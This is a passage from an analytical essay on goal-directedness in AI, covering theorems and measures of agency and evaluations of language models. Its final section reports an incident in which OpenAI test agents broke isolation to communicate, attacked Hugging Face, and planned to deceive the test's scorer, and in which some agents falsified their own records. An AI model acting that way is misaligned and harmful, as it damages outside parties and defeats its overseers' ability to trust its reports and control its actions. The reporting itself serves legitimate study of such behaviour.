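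If the payoffs change so that A leads to 5 points and B to 1, and training continues with the teacher's old marks, the reinforcement learner switches to A. The supervised learner keeps playing B, because the points never affected its choice. Only the reinforcement learner had originally played B for the sake of the points. This is close to what Perry had in mind when he looked for purpose in learning.

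Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text. The model's guess has no effect on which text comes next, so by Butlin's standard this stage does not produce an agent. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers or for completing tasks that take many steps. On his account, a model trained this way could count as an agent, to a degree that depends on how much of its behaviour the later training shaped. It may not have the goal its trainers intended, because their rewards measure what they want only roughly, as in the bottle factory example.

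A difficulty arises when training stops. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before they release it. If the payoffs in the two-move game changed after that, the reinforcement learner might keep playing B, just as the other system would. Its goal would then depend on its history, and an identical program written by hand would not have that goal. Bedau's account had a similar consequence for the thermostat that came together by accident. Butlin's defenders can accept this, since people also keep acting on habits that no longer bring rewards. But some models can detect within a single task that an approach has stopped working and try another, and attributing goals to those models does not require an appeal to history.

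Butlin's distinction does not settle whether the goal belongs to the program or to its programmer. Samuel's program adjusted its weights by looking ahead to the positions that its moves could lead to, so it would probably count as an agent, with winning as its goal. Samuel thought the goal was his because he had decided that winning was what counted. Natural selection made food count for animals in a similar way, but nobody concludes that their hunger belongs to natural selection. Samuel could point out that natural selection, unlike him, wanted nothing, so the hunger could belong only to the animals. This difference is real, but it concerns the trainer, and it is not clear why facts about the trainer should decide whether the trained thing has a goal.

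## Theorems, tests and incidents involving AI systems

People can agree on how well a machine reaches a goal even if they disagree about whether the goal is its own. Mathematicians can therefore ask what success requires without deciding whose goal it is. An early answer from the cyberneticists was that a successful regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates.

### Models inside regulators

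W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem about regulators in 1970. In their set-up, a regulator observes a system's state and responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators leave the least uncertainty about the outcome. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these always respond to the same state in the same way, and they called this matching of responses to states a model of the system.

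The heated room in the earlier examples loses one unit of heat an hour for each degree that it is warmer than the outdoors. A heater with an outdoor thermometer could keep the room at 20 degrees by supplying 30 units an hour when it is −10 outside, 20 when it is 0, and 10 when it is 10. Those three pairs of numbers would be the heater's model of the weather.

Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a regulator can meet Conant and Ashby's definition of a model by responding to every state in the same way. Suppose a room is in a cave that stays at 10 degrees all year. A heater that always supplies 10 units is then a perfect regulator, and the definition makes it a model of the weather even though it never responds to the weather. Conant and Ashby's criterion for success is also odd for anyone interested in purpose, because it does not require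 a reference value. A heater that keeps the room at exactly 5 degrees leaves as little uncertainty about the temperature as one that keeps it at 20.

In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more exact result in control engineering, the internal model principle, for linear systems, where the effects of separate causes add up. If a controller removes the error completely, and continues to do so even when the equipment differs slightly from its specification, it must use feedback from the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

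The "copy" can be simple. To cancel the effect of a cold spell that arrives and stays, a heater needs a part that holds its value when the error is zero, such as a running total of past error. If the temperature outside instead falls by one degree every hour, the heating has to rise by one unit every hour, but the total grows only while some error remains. A controller that adds half a unit of heat per hour for each degree of error will settle two degrees below the target. Adding a running total of the first total removes that error too, if the loop settles. To cancel the daily cycle of warm and cold, the controller would need a part that oscillates once every 24 hours.

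This helps with one problem in the 1943 definition. An observer with only a record of temperatures could not distinguish a heater that used feedback from one that calculated its output from the weather. But the calculating heater depends on exact figures, so the room gets cold if somebody leaves a window open. Perfect regulation that survives such changes is evidence of feedback inside, so outward behaviour can sometimes reveal internal structure. But the principle takes the reference value as given, so it does not help decide whose goal it is.

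### What a general agent has to learn

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model of the world, because a robot can sense the world directly instead. Walter's tortoises had worked in much the same way. Richens and colleagues set out to show that an agent does need a model once it can reach a wide enough range of goals.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed chance of leading to each possible next state. The agent receives goals as instructions. Some goals have several steps to complete in order, and some offer a choice, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. On every goal up to a certain number of steps, the agent's success rate is at least a fixed fraction of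 the best possible agent's. The researchers assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

They proved that the agent's choices then reveal the probabilities that govern its surroundings. A simplified version of the method uses a lever that turns on a red light with probability 0.3. The agent presses button A or button B, then pulls the lever ten times. If it pressed A, it succeeds if the light comes on at most twice. If it pressed B, it succeeds if the light comes on more than twice. A competent agent presses B, which succeeds about 62 per cent of the time. If the experimenter raises the limit from two to three, the agent switches to A, which now succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. Someone who did not know how the lever worked could infer from this switch that the probability of a red light is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pulls, the range would be only about 0.01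 wide.

In the actual theorem, let P be the true chance that an action leads to a certain state, n the greatest number of steps in a goal, and δ the agent's shortfall from the best possible rate of success. The error in the inferred chance is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a P of 0.5, goals of 51 steps guarantee an error of 0.1 or less. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one needs goals of 101 steps for the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the inferred probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

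The result does not extend to simple regulators. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can perfectly secure the immediate result of its next action without its choices revealing anything about these chances. A thermostat reacts to the present reading, so it is much closer to this short-sighted agent than to the general one. The result also requires an agent that sees everything, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title that a similar result holds without that condition.

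"Model" again has a weak meaning here. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

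Richens and colleagues compare three calculations, and this comparison may be the part of their work most useful to the dispute about purpose. One can work out what to do from a goal and a model of the world. One can work out the model from behaviour and a goal, as they did. One can also try to work out the goal from behaviour and a model. Their theorem starts with goals that an experimenter has supplied, so it cannot be evidence that an agent has other goals. Looking for those requires the third calculation.

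### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a given goal. Following Dennett's intentional stance, the measure is based on how well the goal predicts the behaviour.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end equally often. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how far the mouse is directed at getting cheese, one first works out what a mouse would do at every possible rate of success, from always getting the cheese to never getting it, assuming nothing else about the mouse. One then picks the rate that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour, which is 80 per cent.

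The score for a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Someone who knew nothing about cheese would give each direction a probability of one half, and would score

ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the most possible with a single choice between two directions. The same calculation gives scores for other mice and for another candidate goal, that of being at the left end:

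| What the mouse does | Score for getting cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Goes away from the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Turns at random | 0 | 0 |

This measure answers much of Taylor's complaint that any end state can pass for a goal. A mouse that always turns left reaches the cheese half the time, but it scores zero because the cheese's location does not predict where it goes. The measure also allows for incompetence, since a mouse that errs one time in five still gets some credit, and it gives higher scores for success at harder tasks. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on simulated agents that had to reach a target area in a grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target, perfect performance scored lower, because more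 ways of behaving would have reached it, so success was weaker evidence of a goal.

A system that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, much as Wiener's moth and bedbug had the same reference value and opposite wiring. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a minus sign. A more serious problem is that somebody has to propose the goal. A researcher can search through a class of goals and take the highest score, but the class has to exclude some goals. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, every system with completely regular behaviour gets the highest possible score for doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be unhelpful. If the class omits the goal the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

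Two earlier proposals addressed the difficulty differently. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues used a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent pursuing a goal rather than "just a device". In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues asked whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. This test is close to the condition Perry set in 1917 for acting for the sake of a result.

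Kenton's question works well on some old examples. The marble in the bowl scores highly on MacDermott's measure if rolling left or right counts as a choice, but it fails Kenton's question because it would roll to the middle even if arriving there flung it out of the bowl. An ordinary thermostat also fails, because it would keep cooling the room if an electrician connected it to a cooler by mistake. Ashby's homeostat, which found new connections after he reversed one, would pass. However, the question has only a yes-or-no answer, and as MacDermott and colleagues observe, the investigator has to decide by hand which parts of the situation count as rules that could have been different.

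### Trying and failing

A system may miss its goal because it is incapable or because it is not really pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

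Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and making full use of its ability to measure blocks would give 18. If its towers average 17, it scores 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

The experimenters tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all current in early 2025 and since replaced, on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In the first, the model had to measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it had to build those towers while random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The fourth combined all these demands. The experimenters also tested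 each model separately on the parts of each task to estimate its abilities.

Most models fell short of full use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to score slightly below 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, though the difference could have been chance. Each measurement was off by about 10 per cent on average, so a careful builder would repeat it. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once measured five blocks once each and remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

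It is less clear what that something is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be efficiently pursuing a different goal. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions, so in Jonas's terms it measures how well a model serves a purpose and cannot show that the model has one.

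Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They had it find its way to a marked square in grids of various sizes. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is the kind of persistence through changed circumstances that Rosenblueth and Wiener asked for in 1950.

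The experimenters then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and always reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The experimenters suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only the runs without the door might well suppose that the model wanted the key.

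To find out how the model represented its situation, Arghal and colleagues trained a much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were right for about 70 per cent of the squares, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. When a goal is missing or misplaced, one can therefore judge the behaviour by where the system represents the goal to be. But the 58 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid usually bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being correct on an inaccurate reconstruction.

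Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this internal map by replacing part of its activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the goal. Altering one layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where it read the grid or just before it answered. Being able to read the goal's position from the model's activity therefore did not mean they had found a setting that controls its choices, as a thermostat's dial sets the target temperature.

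### Choosing the frame

All these methods leave choices to the investigator. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can avoid such choices. They start from a common account of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuing that goal. They argue that whether a thing meets each condition depends on a prior, arbitrary decision, and they call the set of these decisions a reference frame.

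Some of the cases that Abel and colleagues give are persuasive. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, a program that learns to play a game may use a random-number generator, which one could count as part of the agent or as outside it. Identifying causes is also difficult, because Kenton's test can detect an agent when a situation is described with one set of variables but not when it is described with another. On goals, Abel and colleagues remark that a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

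Something can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and either speed can be measured wrongly. Similarly, once an investigator has chosen the thermostat as the system and 20 degrees as the candidate goal, the furnace's behaviour can show that the hypothesis is wrong. Calling the choice of frame arbitrary also seems too strong. The rock's supposed goal predicts nothing we did not already expect of rocks, whereas the working thermostat's goal predicts what happens when somebody opens a window. Abel and colleagues allow that predictive power might be a principle for choosing a frame, but do not settle whether it is the right one.

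Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win within an hour. If an experimenter has only offered the mouse cheddar, the goals of getting cheddar and of getting cheese predict the same behaviour, so they get the same goal-directedness score.

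The experimenter can offer the mouse brie, following Powers's method of disturbing one variable at a time. There will always be another distinction to test, as Rajcic and Søgaard could reply, but this is equally true of any hypothesis in science, and people usually still call measurements objective. Their argument is stronger if there is sometimes no fact to discover. For example, a mouse that has only encountered cheddar may have no settled preference about brie until it smells some.

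They also imagine a mouse searching a maze with no cheese in it. MacDermott's measure gives the mouse a score of zero, because nothing it does can affect whether it gets cheese. The measure therefore has the same Holy Grail problem as the 1943 definition, and it can be repaired the same way, by looking for the goal inside the seeker.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train another network to tell from the connection strengths which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. But connection strengths are harder to interpret than the activity that Arghal and colleagues examined. The networks were also trained by supervised learning, which by Butlin's standard does not produce an agent.

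Their example of two mice is more troublesome. If both mice want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. That makes the measure impractical, but the goal is still real, as they partly concede. However, many AI agents now work alongside others, and developers may badly need to know what goals their agents have.

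### A motive inferred from an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study what the agents had done and why. METR published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

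Each agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. For many agents this was impossible because the weakness could not be exploited in the required way. They attacked Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than in stealing the answers.

This conclusion is inferred from what the agents did and wrote. They had worked out how to produce the correct codes days before the attack, so they did not need to steal them, and if they had wanted only the codes, they would have had no reason to continue. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Their messages and written reasoning contained many plans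 for getting round this check, and the attack grew out of one of them.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. For several days, hundreds of agents tried to deceive an examiner that did not exist, so no signal from the goal could have guided them. An explanation closer to Taylor's, in terms of desire and belief, does work. One can accept it without deciding whether the agents had desires as people do.

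METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than its three investigators could read. They relied heavily on an AI model to search the material, and found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation were the same model. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own records as an experiment. An agent's written reasoning may not fully show what produces its behaviour, though here it agrees with what the agents did.

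Powers would have wanted to tell some of the agents that the scorer looked only at the code, and see whether they lost interest in Hugging Face. The investigators could not do this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents, and METR had no way to run it. The closest evidence comes from one agent that had been assigning work to many others. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

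Whether the agents' behaviour made sense also depended on where the boundary of the system was drawn. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. This looks like a mistake if the system is a single agent whose goal is to pass its own test, but it makes sense if the system is the whole group and its goal is to find a general way to deceive the scorer. The sacrifice was often small, because the agents that recruited volunteers looked for ones with little time left, and told at least one that it had already spoiled its chance of passing. But an agent with no chance left of passing had nothing to gain for itself by helping. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken one another's requests as instructions. In that case, each agent's goal could have been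 to do what it was asked, and the group need not have had a goal.
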